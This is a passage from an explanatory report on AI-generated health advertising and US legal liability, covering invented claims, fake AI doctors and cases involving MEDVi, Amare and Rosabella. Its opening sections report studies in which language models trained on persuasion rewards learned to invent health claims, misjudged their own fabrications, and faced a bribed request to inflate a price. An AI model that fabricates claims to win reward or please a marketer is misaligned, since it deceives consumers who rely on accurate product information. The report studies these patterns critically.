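The habit carried over to a setting closer to health advertising, in which the model played a nutritionist persuading a patient to improve their energy levels. After training, the larger of the two main models made more than twice as many invented claims here as before, though the test had only 28 conversations. The team also found that false information was associated with greater persuasion, as were some honest techniques, such as logical argument. A reward based only on persuasion doesn't distinguish between them, so training reinforces whichever is easier to find. Prompts that listed forbidden tactics helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued.

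By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behavior after 50 steps of similar training. Wei and colleagues used 100 steps and a different task, and either could explain the difference.

Selection by buyers can also lead models to make unsupported claims without any training. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, told models to get a data-collection tool chosen more often and showed them how often buyers had picked each competing tool. Over repeated rounds, all five commercial models claimed more and more features. Listings for Amazon data tools by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with an average of 4.7 unsupported claims, while the other four models averaged at most 0.8. A company's choice of model may therefore greatly affect how many unsupported claims its advertising makes,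 though results for data tools may not carry over to supplements.

The buyers in that market were AI agents, which shoppers increasingly use as assistants. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that invented clinical trials and endorsements work well on AI systems that recommend products. Sellers who compete for these recommendations therefore have a reason to make claims that sound scientific.

### What selection does to 10,000 ads

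Suppose a company generates 10,000 versions of an ad for its multivitamin, and 2% of them, or 200 ads, contain an unsupported claim. If an employee reads 100 versions at random, the chance of finding at least one bad ad is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the sample will contain only two bad ads on average, and removing them leaves 198. Finding the rest means checking every version, which in practice takes software.

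Now suppose that the company publishes the versions that do best in a test, and that versions with an unsupported claim are three times as likely to be chosen. Their share of the published ads is

(3 × 0.02) / (3 × 0.02 + 0.98) ≈ 5.8%.

If the company publishes 1,000 ads, about 58 make unsupported claims instead of 20. If it then trains the model on the published ads, and the next batch has the same mix, a second round of selection raises the share to about 16% and a third raises it to 36%, even though no one at the company has asked for unsupported claims.

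These results depend heavily on the invented factor of three. If the advantage is 1.3 times, close to the margin by which El and Zou's readers preferred the trained copy, three rounds raise the share from 2% to only about 4.3%.

### When there is no fixed ad to review

A reviewer can approve a magazine ad because every reader will see the same page. Software can now write the ad after the viewer arrives, using their question, location or earlier purchases. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) calls these ads generative, as opposed to static. The wording changes with each prompt, and even the same prompt can produce different wording because models choose words partly by chance.

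Before launch, the company can review the model, the instructions, the product data and a sample of the output, but not the ad a particular person will see, because that ad doesn't exist yet. If a customer later complains that an ad promised to cure her fatigue, the company may run the same prompt again and get a harmless sentence. Unless it saved the original text, it may be unable to confirm what she saw.

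Combining approved pieces of ad text causes a milder version of this problem. MarketingFM typically writes 12 headlines and three descriptions for each keyword. Even if an ad shows only one headline and one description, that makes 36 possible pairs per keyword, or 360,000 for 10,000 keywords. A headline about winter and a description about a healthy nose and throat may each pass review but together imply that the product prevents colds.

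### Model error and deliberate deception

Sometimes the person prompting the model wants a false claim. *DECOR* (2026), a paper on detecting deception by language models, includes a test prompt from a fictional marketing manager selling headphones worth about $80. The manager wants to inflate the original price so that the discount looks bigger, and offers the model a share of the bonus. The manager knows the true price, so a model that complies is helping to hide it, not filling a gap by mistake. Similarly, TruHeight's contractor allegedly used ChatGPT to write comments for fake accounts.

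A model error occurs when the prompt asks for accurate copy and the model adds a benefit that nobody supplied. Better product data and training can reduce such errors, but they won't stop a person who wants to deceive. Many cases fall between error and deception. A marketer may ask for "the strongest possible claim" without checking the output, or keep using a system after seeing it invent benefits. Repeated false claims are hard to call accidental, even if the marketer didn't intend the first.

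A model's deception can also look like error. Wei and colleagues took false statements that their models had made in court and asked the same models whether those statements were true. Sometimes a model labeled its own fabrication true, and this became more common with further training. In other cases it labeled the statement false, even though it had presented it as evidence. Models that the team then trained to spot fabrications almost perfectly still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

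A shopper who reads an unsupported claim that a supplement is "clinically proven" can't tell whether the model added the claim or a marketer asked for it. If the company kept the prompt, the product record and the earlier drafts, they would usually show which.

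## Is the advertiser responsible for claims written by software, affiliates or agencies?

An advertiser that publishes a false claim has usually broken the law, even if a language model added the claim without being asked. For example, a company that publishes "clinically proven" without a trial is liable under the FTC Act whether its owner, a contractor or software wrote the words.

### Why intent doesn't matter

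To prove deception under the act, the FTC doesn't have to show what the advertiser knew or intended. As the FTC staff put it, the law focuses "not on the marketer's intent, but on the consumer's understanding".

A buyer who spends $40 on a useless supplement loses $40 whether the seller lied or made a mistake. Requiring intent would also reward companies for not checking their ads. A seller that published 10,000 generated ads unread could truthfully deny knowing what was in them, while a competitor that read its ads and let a doubtful claim through could not.

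Blaming AI for an advertising claim is an even weaker excuse than blaming an agency. An agency is a separate business that the FTC can sue alongside its client, but a language model is not a legal person. Once a company publishes the model's copy, the claims are the company's own.

Some companies instead try to disclaim responsibility for AI output. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, quotes a website notice from MEDVi, a telehealth company that markets weight-loss drugs. The notice warned that AI may have generated some of the text and images, and that the company gave no warranty of their accuracy. Such a notice can't replace evidence, and a general warning that a claim might be wrong suggests that nobody checked it.

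The Advertising Standards Authority, the UK's advertising regulator, also gives advertisers primary responsibility for their ads, even if software generates and distributes them automatically.

Knowledge does matter in US law when the FTC wants to hold an ad agency liable, and often when it wants money.

### Officers and ad agencies

The FTC staff's guidance warns, "Anyone participating in deceptive marketing is potentially liable." The agency has taken action against owners, corporate officers, ad agencies, distributors, retailers, infomercial producers and expert endorsers.

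A court can issue an order against an officer who either took part in the deceptive marketing or had the authority to control it. The final orders against TruHeight and NextMed therefore bind the people who ran those companies as well as the companies. A chief executive who has never used the company's ad-writing tool can still be subject to an order, because they have the authority to stop its use.

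Making an officer pay is harder because courts generally require proof that the officer knew about the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or strongly suspected fraud and avoided finding out.

An ad agency's liability depends on how much it took part in making the ad and whether it knew or should have known the claim was deceptive. In 2018 the agency Marketing Architects agreed to pay $2 million to settle charges by the FTC and the state of Maine over radio ads it created for weight-loss products.

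Suppose a vitamin company sends its agency a product record that lists only "60 tablets, 13 vitamins, 8 minerals", and the agency's language model returns "clinically proven energy". The agency can see that the record mentions no trial. If it runs the claim without asking the client for a trial, it will struggle to argue that it had no reason to doubt the claim. If the client supplies a trial that looks sound but has a subtle statistical flaw, the agency has a much better defense. The client is liable for the claim in both cases.

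### Distributors' posts: the Amare case

Many supplement companies sell through people they don't employ. Amare Global, a Utah company, sells supplements through thousands of "brand partners", who earn commissions on their own sales and on the sales of people they recruit. On June 2, 2026, the FTC sued Amare and three individuals. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) challenges claims that products such as Happy Juice and Kids Mood+ improve depression, anxiety and ADHD in adults and children. According to the FTC's announcement, some brand partners also claimed that the products reduce the risk of suicide in children.

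The company said its supplements act on the "gut-brain axis" and raise neurotransmitters such as serotonin and dopamine. The FTC's expert, a psychiatrist at Wake Forest University, objects that serotonin and dopamine made outside the brain don't cross into it. Even a proven rise in the gut would therefore not show an effect on mood. He would require randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of the products themselves.

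The FTC argues that Amare's brand partners were its "actual or apparent agents", although the company pays them as independent contractors. That would make Amare liable for the claims they made on its behalf. An actual agent is someone the company has authorized to act for it. An apparent agent is someone customers reasonably believe has that authority because of how the company presents them.

The FTC supports this argument with details of how Amare worked:

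- It sold almost all its products through brand partners and called them its "lifeblood".
- It trained them and supplied graphics, logos and marketing material.
- It gave each one a personalized page on its own website, with the partner's name and contact details under the Amare logo.

A parent who clicked the link in a brand partner's post would therefore arrive at Amare's site and buy from Amare.

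According to the complaint, the claims began with Amare and its leaders, and brand partners then repeated and often strengthened them. Low earnings may have encouraged the partners to do this. Recruits heard that they could make $500 a month, but Amare disclosed that a typical partner brought in $25 a month before expenses. Language models can also strengthen claims, so a company that gives its sellers an AI writing tool along with its marketing material should expect some of their posts to make stronger claims than the original.

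Amare had a compliance department and rules about health claims, but the FTC alleges that it seldom enforced them. According to the FTC, deceptive posts often stayed online for days, months or years, and the company regularly failed to freeze commissions or suspend the people responsible. The FTC also alleges that Amare featured brand partners at conventions after recognizing that their claims broke its policies. If the FTC can prove this, the written rules will probably hurt Amare, because they show that it knew which posts were a problem.

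These are allegations, and the facts about control are unusually strong. They leave open how much monitoring would be enough for a company that made a real effort, and how the argument would apply to marketers who never claim to represent the company.

Two of the three individual defendants show that people can become responsible for the same claims in different ways. Shawn Talbott, Amare's chief science officer until October 2024, was in charge of the evidence behind the products, and the FTC alleges that he made many of the claims himself. Patrick Hintze, the "founding brand partner", heads the sales network, with all the other brand partners below him. The FTC alleges that he referred sellers to Talbott when they had questions about the products.

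David Chung bought into Amare only in December 2023 and became its chief executive in July 2025. The FTC's case against him is based largely on what he knew and could have stopped. The agency alleges that he acknowledged at a company convention in July 2024 that Amare lacked evidence for both the ingredients and the finished products, yet didn't stop the sales.

### MEDVi: AI tools, affiliates and invented doctors

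MEDVi's advertising came partly from AI tools and partly from affiliates, outside marketers who earn a commission on sales from their ads. Matthew Gallagher built the company with very few people. According to Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees*, it had sales of $401 million in 2025, its first full year, and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026. The New York Times, which profiled the company on April 2, 2026, checked its revenue and profits against its financial records.

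MEDVi's two full-time employees are Gallagher and his brother Elliot. Gallagher used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, along with the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway. The company used AI to write its software and website copy, produce images and videos for its ads, and handle customer service. It also used contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance.

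On April 3, 2026, Buntz and his publication, *Drug Discovery & Development*, searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram, and found more than 5,000 active ads for "medvi". Many ran under the names of doctors who don't appear to exist. The page of "Dr. Robert Whitworth", which advertised an erectile dysfunction product, was categorized as an "Entertainment website" and listed a Montana address that doesn't seem to exist either. Another doctor was called "Professor Albust Dongledore". Several of these personas used the same script word for word.

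Business Insider found similar pages. "Dr. Matthew Anderson MD" had an Angolan phone number and a page that once belonged to a gospel musician. The page of "Dr. Spencer Langford MD" had links to a clothing store in the Republic of Congo. Some pictures contained garbled text or the watermark of Google's Gemini, both signs of AI generation. After Business Insider asked Gallagher about the ads, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800.

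Gallagher acknowledged that the first version of the company's own website also contained AI-generated photos, as well as before-and-after weight-loss pictures made by putting new faces on photos found online. Fine print at the bottom of the site stated that people in the ads "may be actors or AI portraying doctors".

#### How much of the advertising came from affiliates?

Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates accounted for "maybe 30%" of MEDVi's advertising. He said the company's policy was to disclose when an actor or AI portrayed a doctor, or not to use such portrayals, and that the company worked to take down affiliates' ads that broke this rule.

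Court filings suggest that affiliates brought in much of MEDVi's revenue. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) describes a contract dispute between MEDVi and The Offer, a Canadian company that sent it customers for a fee per sale. The Offer told the court that it had generated "tens of millions of dollars in revenues to Medvi per month". MEDVi's sales averaged about $33 million a month in 2025, so even $20 million a month would be about 60% of the total.

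The two accounts may both be true, since MEDVi was growing quickly and a share of advertising isn't the same as a share of sales. The Offer was also suing over about $1.06 million in unpaid invoices, which gave it a reason to emphasize its contribution. Still, at least one affiliate seems to have been a major source of customers.

The contract also shows that MEDVi worked closely with this affiliate, because it required MEDVi to maintain custom landing pages for The Offer's traffic, with code to track the results. A company that sets up an affiliate's landing pages is in a good position to ask what the ads promised. These pages resemble Amare's personalized sales pages, but Amare also trained its sellers and presented them to the public as its own. There is less evidence that MEDVi did either.

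The judge in the contract case allowed the seizure of assets from both MEDVi and Gallagher to secure the debt. Gallagher's own assets were at risk because he had personally guaranteed MEDVi's payments. The FTC would not need a guarantee to pursue him personally. As the sole owner of a two-person company, he would find it very hard to argue that he lacked the authority to control its marketing.

#### The FDA letter and the founder's reply

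On February 20, 2026, six weeks before the New York Times profile, the FDA sent a warning letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" objecting to the website medvi.io. The site offered compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients of the weight-loss drugs Wegovy and Zepbound. Compounded drugs are prepared by a pharmacy and are not approved by the FDA.

The FDA objected that the site made MEDVi look like the maker of the drugs, even though outside pharmacies prepared them. It also said lines such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated the compounded versions.

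Gallagher responded on April 8 that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate marketing agency, that MEDVi's real address was medvi.org, and that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA". He said MEDVi had made the affiliate remove the material. According to Moneywise, he had also told Business Insider that the marketer used the company's name without permission.

Dupré's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* gives several reasons to doubt this account. When her outlet, Futurism, first reported on medvi.io in May 2025, the site carried no notice that an affiliate ran it, and it directed inquiries to a medvi.org address. In December 2025, when the FDA reviewed medvi.io, medvi.org's homepage showed the same MEDVi-branded bottles that the FDA later called misleading. MEDVi didn't answer when Futurism asked who the affiliate was and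 when it had taken over the site.

The April 8 statement also said MEDVi had only "recently become aware" of ads with doctors that AI may have generated. But Buntz points out that by April 3 Gallagher was already defending such images online by comparing them to stock photos.

If an affiliate did run medvi.io, MEDVi could credibly argue that someone else wrote the copy. Its argument that it wasn't responsible for the copy would be weaker, particularly if it paid the affiliate for the resulting sales. That argument would be stronger if a marketer had used the name without any arrangement. Gallagher's two descriptions, an affiliate whose copy was outdated and a marketer without permission to use the name, therefore have different implications for MEDVi's responsibility.

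#### A pill with no human trials

The FDA letter didn't address the weakest health claim connected with MEDVi, that tirzepatide works as a pill. The FDA has approved tirzepatide only as an injection. Digestive enzymes break the molecule down, and Eli Lilly, which makes the approved injections, told Fierce Healthcare that no oral version has been studied in humans. Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1* reports that customer Darby Day alleges he paid $279.99 through MEDVi for a month's supply of oral tirzepatide.

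Day's class action is against OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx, not MEDVi. In the complaint, his law firm, Chimicles (2026), calls the pills "modern-day snake oil" and argues that they do nothing. Dupré found that in April 2026 a page on medvi.org still showed a MEDVi-branded bottle of the pills, described as medication for "medical weight management". Gallagher had called that address his own, so he couldn't easily attribute the page to an affiliate.

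#### Who has taken action

In September 2025 the National Consumers League and other groups asked the FTC to investigate MEDVi and five other telehealth companies. No FTC suit against MEDVi has been confirmed. The FTC and five states are pursuing a case against a different telehealth company, Hims & Hers, over the sharing of customers' health information (FTC, 2026).

By April 7, 2026, Keeler had counted five lawsuits, all private, with four in federal court and one in state court. Apart from Day's case and the dispute with The Offer, they are about unsolicited text messages and spam email. The email case, *James v. Medvi*, comes closest to testing whether the company is responsible for its affiliates. The complaint alleges that MEDVi pays affiliates to send mass emails with false sender details, and cites one email that gave the address "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA". It seeks $1,000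 for each illegal email under California law and estimates that the class includes at least 100,000 people, so the damages could exceed $100 million.

Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so consumers can't sue under it. Private plaintiffs rely instead on spam, fraud or state consumer protection laws, and most of their suits won't decide whether MEDVi had evidence for its health claims.

### The FDA's other letters

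MEDVi's letter was one of many. The FDA sent more than 40 letters to telehealth sellers in late 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026). It sent letters to thirty more companies in early March, according to Greenbaum's *FDA Warns Telehealth Companies Over GLP-1 Marketing* (2026). Another 25 followed on June 16.

Each of the June letters contains up to three objections. Some sellers put their own names on the labels of drugs they didn't make, some implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated the drugs, and some described the pharmacy as "FDA-approved" or "FDA-licensed", a status the FDA doesn't grant to these pharmacies.

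The legal basis is misbranding under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, not deception under the FTC Act. The FDA explains the two relevant provisions in *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), a letter to a Texas seller dated the same day as MEDVi's. A drug is misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading "in any particular", and a compounded drug is also misbranded if the same is true of its advertising or promotion.

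The FDA doesn't have to prove intent here either. But its letters concern who made the drug and whether the FDA approved it, so they don't establish that a seller lacks evidence that the drug causes weight loss. The letters are warnings, not court rulings. A company has fifteen working days to respond, and if it doesn't fix the problem, the government can seek to seize the products or obtain an injunction.

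The Viv letter also holds the company responsible for finding the cause of any violation and preventing a repeat. A seller that blames its software or an affiliate would still have to explain how it will prevent more misleading pages.

### What the FTC can recover

The FTC is using section 13(b) of the FTC Act in its new case against Amare. The section lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, which can stop the claims and require evidence for future ones. The FTC can also seek corrective advertising and, in the worst cases, a ban on certain kinds of marketing. For decades it used section 13(b) to get money back for consumers as well, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the section doesn't authorize this.

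The FTC can still obtain refunds, but usually more slowly. If it wins a final order in its own administrative process, it can go to court under section 19 of the act, where it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A seller that promptly removed a single benefit invented by its software might avoid refunds under this test, but one that kept publishing after seeing the software invent benefits would have a much weaker defense. Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement, as TruHeight did.

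Civil penalties punish the company and go to the government, not to customers. The FTC can seek them from a company that violates one of its final orders. It can also seek them from a company under no order, if that company knew the Commission had already found the practice unlawful in a case against someone else.

To establish that knowledge, the FTC sends companies notices that describe the earlier decisions. In April 2023 it sent notices about unsupported product claims to about 670 companies that sell over-the-counter drugs, supplements and other health products. After receiving one, a company can hardly argue that it didn't know health claims need scientific evidence. MEDVi was incorporated in April 2024, so it wasn't among the original recipients.

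If each ad counted as a separate violation, 5,000 ads could in theory bring a penalty of about $265 million, at the maximum of $53,088 per violation. Real penalties are usually far lower, because courts consider how blameworthy the company was and what it can afford. Courts don't seem to have decided whether a company has the required knowledge if it received a notice but never read the ads its software published.

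A company that employs someone under a court order faces a further risk. In 2005 Talbott settled an earlier FTC case over supplements that he claimed would reduce the stress hormone cortisol, cause weight loss and lower the risk of Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and cancer. The resulting order bars him from making, or helping others make, health claims without competent and reliable scientific evidence. Hintze has been under a similar order since 2013.

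On June 11, 2026, the FTC asked the court that issued Talbott's order to begin contempt proceedings. The FTC's *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion for an Order to Show Cause* (2026) names Talbott, Amare, Hintze and Hiep Tran, Amare's founding chief executive. Only Talbott was a party to the order, but it also binds people and companies "in active concert or participation with him". The FTC alleges that Amare knew about the order when it hired him in 2017.

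The FTC can seek compensation through contempt despite *AMG*, because a court can make people who violate its orders compensate those they harmed. The FTC is seeking an injunction in its new lawsuit and full compensation for consumers in its contempt motion. If Amare had hired a scientist who was not already under such an order, the FTC would have needed another way to get refunds for the same ads.

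Civil contempt doesn't require intent, but the government must meet the same high standard of proof as in its failed contempt case against Bayer. Talbott's order also predates the 2022 guidance, so Amare could argue, as Bayer did, that the order never clearly demanded clinical trials. That argument would be harder to make for a children's supplement sold as a depression treatment than for Bayer's probiotic.

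## What if the doctor or patient in the ad does not exist?

An invented doctor or patient, like those in the ads for MEDVi, adds claims that evidence about the product can't support. Suppose a seller has a good trial showing that its supplement improves joint flexibility. If an AI-generated woman in its video says she can climb the stairs again, that claim is still false because she doesn't exist. If an AI-generated man in a white coat recommends the supplement, viewers will probably assume, wrongly, that a doctor has looked at the evidence.

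A patient's story also suggests what other buyers can expect, so even a real customer's truthful testimonial isn't enough for the FTC, as the consumer group Truth in Advertising notes in *Monetizing Minors*. A seller can at least compare a real customer's 16-pound loss with the average in a trial, but an avatar's 16-pound loss is invented, either in the prompt or by the model.

Even vague praise can become a factual claim when the speaker seems to have used the product. In January 2026 a federal judge in Washington considered a complaint by the fashion seller Shein about influencers paid by its rival Temu, one of whom had called Temu's clothes "cheaper but way better quality". Courts often treat "better" as puffery, but the judge let the claim proceed, partly because consumers assume that influencers have tried what they promote. Tushnet (2026), in *Temu's "cheaper and way better quality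 than Shein" claims were potentially falsifiable*, is sympathetic to the ruling but doubts that every court would agree.

MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes a vice president of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US ad industry's self-regulator, as saying that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits". The law firm Revision Legal advises against having a virtual endorser say even that a drink tastes great. Opinions about taste are normally puffery, but an avatar can't have such an opinion.

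In July 2026, *The New York Times* found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and influencers promoting supplements to Americans, according to MediaPost. The trade publication BeautyMatter reports that many of them appeared to offer medical expertise.

### Rules on fake testimonials and synthetic people

The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the agency applies the ban on deception to testimonials and paid recommendations. Like the 2022 health guidance, they are the agency's interpretation of the law and are not legally binding on their own.

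The FTC's Consumer Review Rule, which took effect in October 2024, is binding. It bans fake reviews, buying positive or negative reviews, suppressing negative ones, and using fake signs of influence such as purchased followers. The FTC can seek a civil penalty for each violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Advertising Law Compliance in 2026* (2026). In December 2025 the agency warned ten companies about possible violations, including generating fake reviews.

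A company usually faces a penalty only if it was under an order or knew of an earlier decision, but the rule removes that condition for fake reviews and testimonials. A seller with no history at the agency could therefore face a penalty for inventing a customer, even if it would face none for the customer's unsupported claim.

An invented patient's story fits the rule well, but an invented doctor who recommends a product without claiming to have taken it fits less clearly. The FTC would probably challenge the doctor ad under the general ban on deception, which it can use against any ad that misrepresents its evidence.

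New York was the first state to require advertisers to disclose AI-generated people. Since June 9, 2026, advertisers must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" in images or video that reach New York audiences. The term means an AI-generated human likeness that doesn't depict a real living person. Penalties rise with repeated violations. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers note that earlier state laws mostly regulated AI providers, chatbots and automated decisions, while New York's applies to the advertiser who uses the finished image. The European Union's AI Act may also require a visible label on realistic AI content in ads likely to reach people there. Ad platforms have their own labelling rules.

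NAD can't impose penalties, but it can refer cases to the government. When the bandage maker ASO didn't follow its recommendations about a claim to heal wounds "2x faster", NAD referred the company to the FTC and the FDA. It has also reviewed claims made by paid promoters. BBB National Programs' *2025 Digital Advertising Digest* (2025) reports that in January 2025 NAD reviewed a teenage influencer's posts about an eyelash serum from NuOrganic Cosmetics and recommended that the company take steps regarding its influencers, including paid TikTok affiliates.

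### What an "AI-generated" label fixes

Labeling a person in an ad as AI-generated corrects only the false belief that the person is real. Suppose a vitamin seller's video shows an AI-generated woman describing how exhausted she was before she found the tablets. Even with a clear label, some viewers would think that a customer had told the company this story, and many would think that the tablets relieve fatigue. The seller needs evidence that the tablets relieve fatigue whether or not the ad carries a label.

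According to *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, from NAD's parent organization, BBB National Programs, a label is insufficient when the main deception is a nonexistent human endorsement. A synthetic performer can't claim to be human or to speak from experience, because the label would contradict the claim instead of making it true. FTC staff reason the same way about an acne app with a notice that it is for entertainment only.

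Practising lawyers are a little more cautious, because no court has decided the question. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* considers a video that looks like an ordinary TikTok post, with an AI disclaimer in fine print at the bottom. Viewers may still believe that a real customer used the product, and the firm's lawyer wouldn't be surprised if the FTC said that the disclaimer failed to correct this impression. The closest precedent is an FTC settlement with an electronics manufacturer and a media company, whose hosts had described their experience of a product they had never used. The hosts were real people, so the only deception was the invented experience.

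Generated pictures of results raise a similar problem. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, the Supreme Court considered a commercial in which shaving cream seemed to soften sandpaper. The surface was a prop, and the Court agreed that viewers weren't seeing the demonstration they thought they were. NAD later objected to mascara ads that used lash inserts, because buyers could think the mascara produced the whole effect. Both cases predate generative AI, but a generated video of a rash fading under a cream would raise the same objection. Labelling the video as AI-generated would not give the seller evidence that the cream works or that it works that fast.

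Advertisers can use a synthetic presenter honestly. In the joint supplement example, a clearly labelled avatar could probably say that people over 65 became more flexible in a 12-week trial, because the avatar would not be claiming personal experience and the seller would have evidence for the statement.

### Weeping women and a singing landscaper

Two reports from October 2026 show how a fictional character can make a health claim that the seller never states directly. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a TikTok account called WellWithHer that promotes Enzo, an app that reminds people to take their injections of GLP-1s, the class of weight-loss drugs that includes semaglutide. In one post, an AI-generated woman cries in bed because her sister has discovered the injections she hid for six months. In another, a woman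 cries in her office cubicle over a text from her daughter "Emma", who has found the medicine in the fridge and is proud of her.

In the invented message, the fictional daughter Emma also writes that her mother has been "way less tired lately". This is a health claim about the drug, not the app, so a company that sells only a tracker may never have considered whether it has evidence for it. A label on the weeping woman wouldn't tell viewers whether GLP-1 drugs make people less tired.

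The supplement company Resilia uses characters in its ads that nobody could mistake for real people. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, 2026) reports that the company has launched more than 8,000 ads on Google in about a year and a half, 7,000 of them on YouTube, and had about 480 on Meta's platforms. Many are animated musicals. In one seven-minute film that uses antisemitic stereotypes, a cartoon landscaper learns that the elderly residents of a Jewish family's estate owe their long lives to aged garlic. The name of the capsules for sale first appears more than six minutes into the film. Other ads feature songs about weight loss.

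A cartoon like this probably needs no AI label. Loeb & Loeb's lawyer thinks that obviously fictional content, such as dragons over a city, is unlikely to require one, and New York's law applies to synthetic performers who look like real people. But the story links garlic with long life and then offers the viewer garlic. Resilia could argue that nobody takes a musical literally, which would be a good defense for the landscaper's love affair but a weaker one for the link between garlic and long life, since the film exists to sell garlic.

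### Rosabella's AI doctors

In February 2026 the supplement company Humann, which sells a beetroot product called SuperBeets, sued a competitor, Ambrosia Brands, over hundreds of TikTok Shop videos advertising its Rosabella supplements. Creators on TikTok Shop earn a commission when viewers buy a product through a link in their video. According to 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements Recalled By the FDA*, Humann alleges that Ambrosia coached creators in a private Discord channel and that many of the resulting ads featured fake doctors.

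The complaint describes a June 14, 2025 post by the account "poormaninla". In it, a speaker in surgical scrubs introduces a doctor in a white coat, who promotes the products' health benefits. Humann alleges that all or nearly all of the doctors in these posts are fictitious, that the claims about beetroot are unfounded, and that some of the videos are racist.

One creator, Harry Chang from New Zealand, explained in a YouTube tutorial how he made a Rosabella video about a "Nigerian secret" to a clean liver. He copied the script of another TikTok account and changed it to suggest that people in Africa or Asia had long used the remedy. He generated a woman in a surgical mask with Google's Veo 3 and a second woman, speaking on a stage, with the avatar tool HeyGen. He then added a synthetic voice from ElevenLabs. The video got 1.3 million views, and according to the tutorial's title, he earned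 $67,420 from it.

The steps Chang described don't include checking whether the product does anything for the liver. The claim came from another seller's video, and that seller may have copied it too. He chose the speakers for their credibility. He said older avatars look wiser and advised anyone selling to a 50-year-old to "make your avatar 50 years old".

Ambrosia argues that Humann hasn't alleged facts showing that it "induced or materially contributed to" what the creators did. Rosabella earlier told 404 Media that it didn't use AI-generated accounts to promote its products, and that its popularity came from real customers and creators.

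404 Media found evidence that is hard to reconcile with that account. Rosabella's founder, Luca Washenko, described himself in a recruitment video as one of the lead coaches on its Discord server and said the company had paid creators more than $400,000 in the previous month. At a meetup, he gave Chang a Rolex on stage. A company Washenko founded, which uses the Rosabella logo, advertised for an editor to make ten AI videos a day from "preset scripts and styles". The listing also asked for "compliant" content. If Ambrosia's own staff made some of the videos, Ambrosia would be responsible for those regardless of whether it induced others to make videos. Humann would still have to connect particular videos to those staff.

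### What a competitor has to prove

Competitors can't enforce the FTC Act, so Humann must rely on the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets companies sue each other for false advertising. It covers commercial advertising that misrepresents the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the main requirements in a January 2026 opinion in the Shein case, *Roadget Business PTE. Ltd. v. PDD Holdings Inc*.

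The competitor must show that a statement is either literally false or likely to mislead consumers. This is harder than the FTC's task, because the FTC can win by showing that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence. Humann may have to prove that beetroot powder doesn't have the effects claimed in the videos, which could take expert testimony or a trial.

Ambiguous wording can also defeat a competitor's lawsuit. According to the SDNY Blog, a New York federal judge on July 31, 2026, dismissed a suit by Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, against the telehealth company Zealthy because Zealthy's statements about compounded drugs could be read as accurate. Under the FTC's test, by contrast, a seller is liable if one of two reasonable readings is false.

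If the doctor is invented, Humann can prove falsity much more easily, because it need only show that he doesn't exist. Ambrosia could reply that the doctor's existence isn't a quality of the powder. Humann's better argument would be that a doctor's recommendation implies medical support for the product, and that buyers care about this.

The competitor must ordinarily also show that the deception directly caused it economic or reputational harm. Humann argues that Rosabella's claims undermine public confidence in other beetroot products. Disappointed buyers might well give up on beetroot, but 1.3 million views of an exciting promise could also increase demand for every brand's supplements. Evidence that customers switched from SuperBeets to Rosabella would be more persuasive.

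Finally, the advertiser must be responsible for the statement. At this early stage of the case, the Shein court accepted two theories of responsibility: agency, where paid influencers speak for the company, and contributory false advertising, where the company knowingly induced or caused someone else's false advertising, or materially participated in it. No court in that circuit had decided whether the Lanham Act allows the second theory. Temu warned that it would create "untold liability" for strangers' posts, and the court answered that a plaintiff must prove the company's own knowing or material part in them.

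Temu's alleged role was unusually clear, because Shein said Temu had given influencers guidelines with the captions to use. Payment alone may not make an influencer a company's agent. In a dispute between two sellers of cellular-health supplements, ChromaDex and Elysium, a New York judge held that a blogger wasn't ChromaDex's agent, although he owned its shares and the company paid him for referring customers, according to the SDNY Blog. Links to a company's shop suggest a connection but don't show that the company directed the posts. Kelley Drye's *Cat Fight Ends Up in Court* describes a suit in which the litter-box maker Meowant blames its rival PetPivot for two influencers' fake reviews. The videos all link to PetPivot's TikTok store, but it isn't clear why Meowant thinks PetPivot directed them.

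Rosabella's alleged coaching puts it closer to Temu than to ChromaDex, though much depends on what the coaches taught. Supplying a health claim, or recommending an invented doctor to make it, would be much stronger evidence of inducement than showing a creator how to match a voice to a face, which is ordinary technical help. No court appears to have ruled on Ambrosia's defense. If the suit proceeds, the Discord messages will probably be the most important evidence.

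## Can the makers of AI tools or the ad platforms be held liable?

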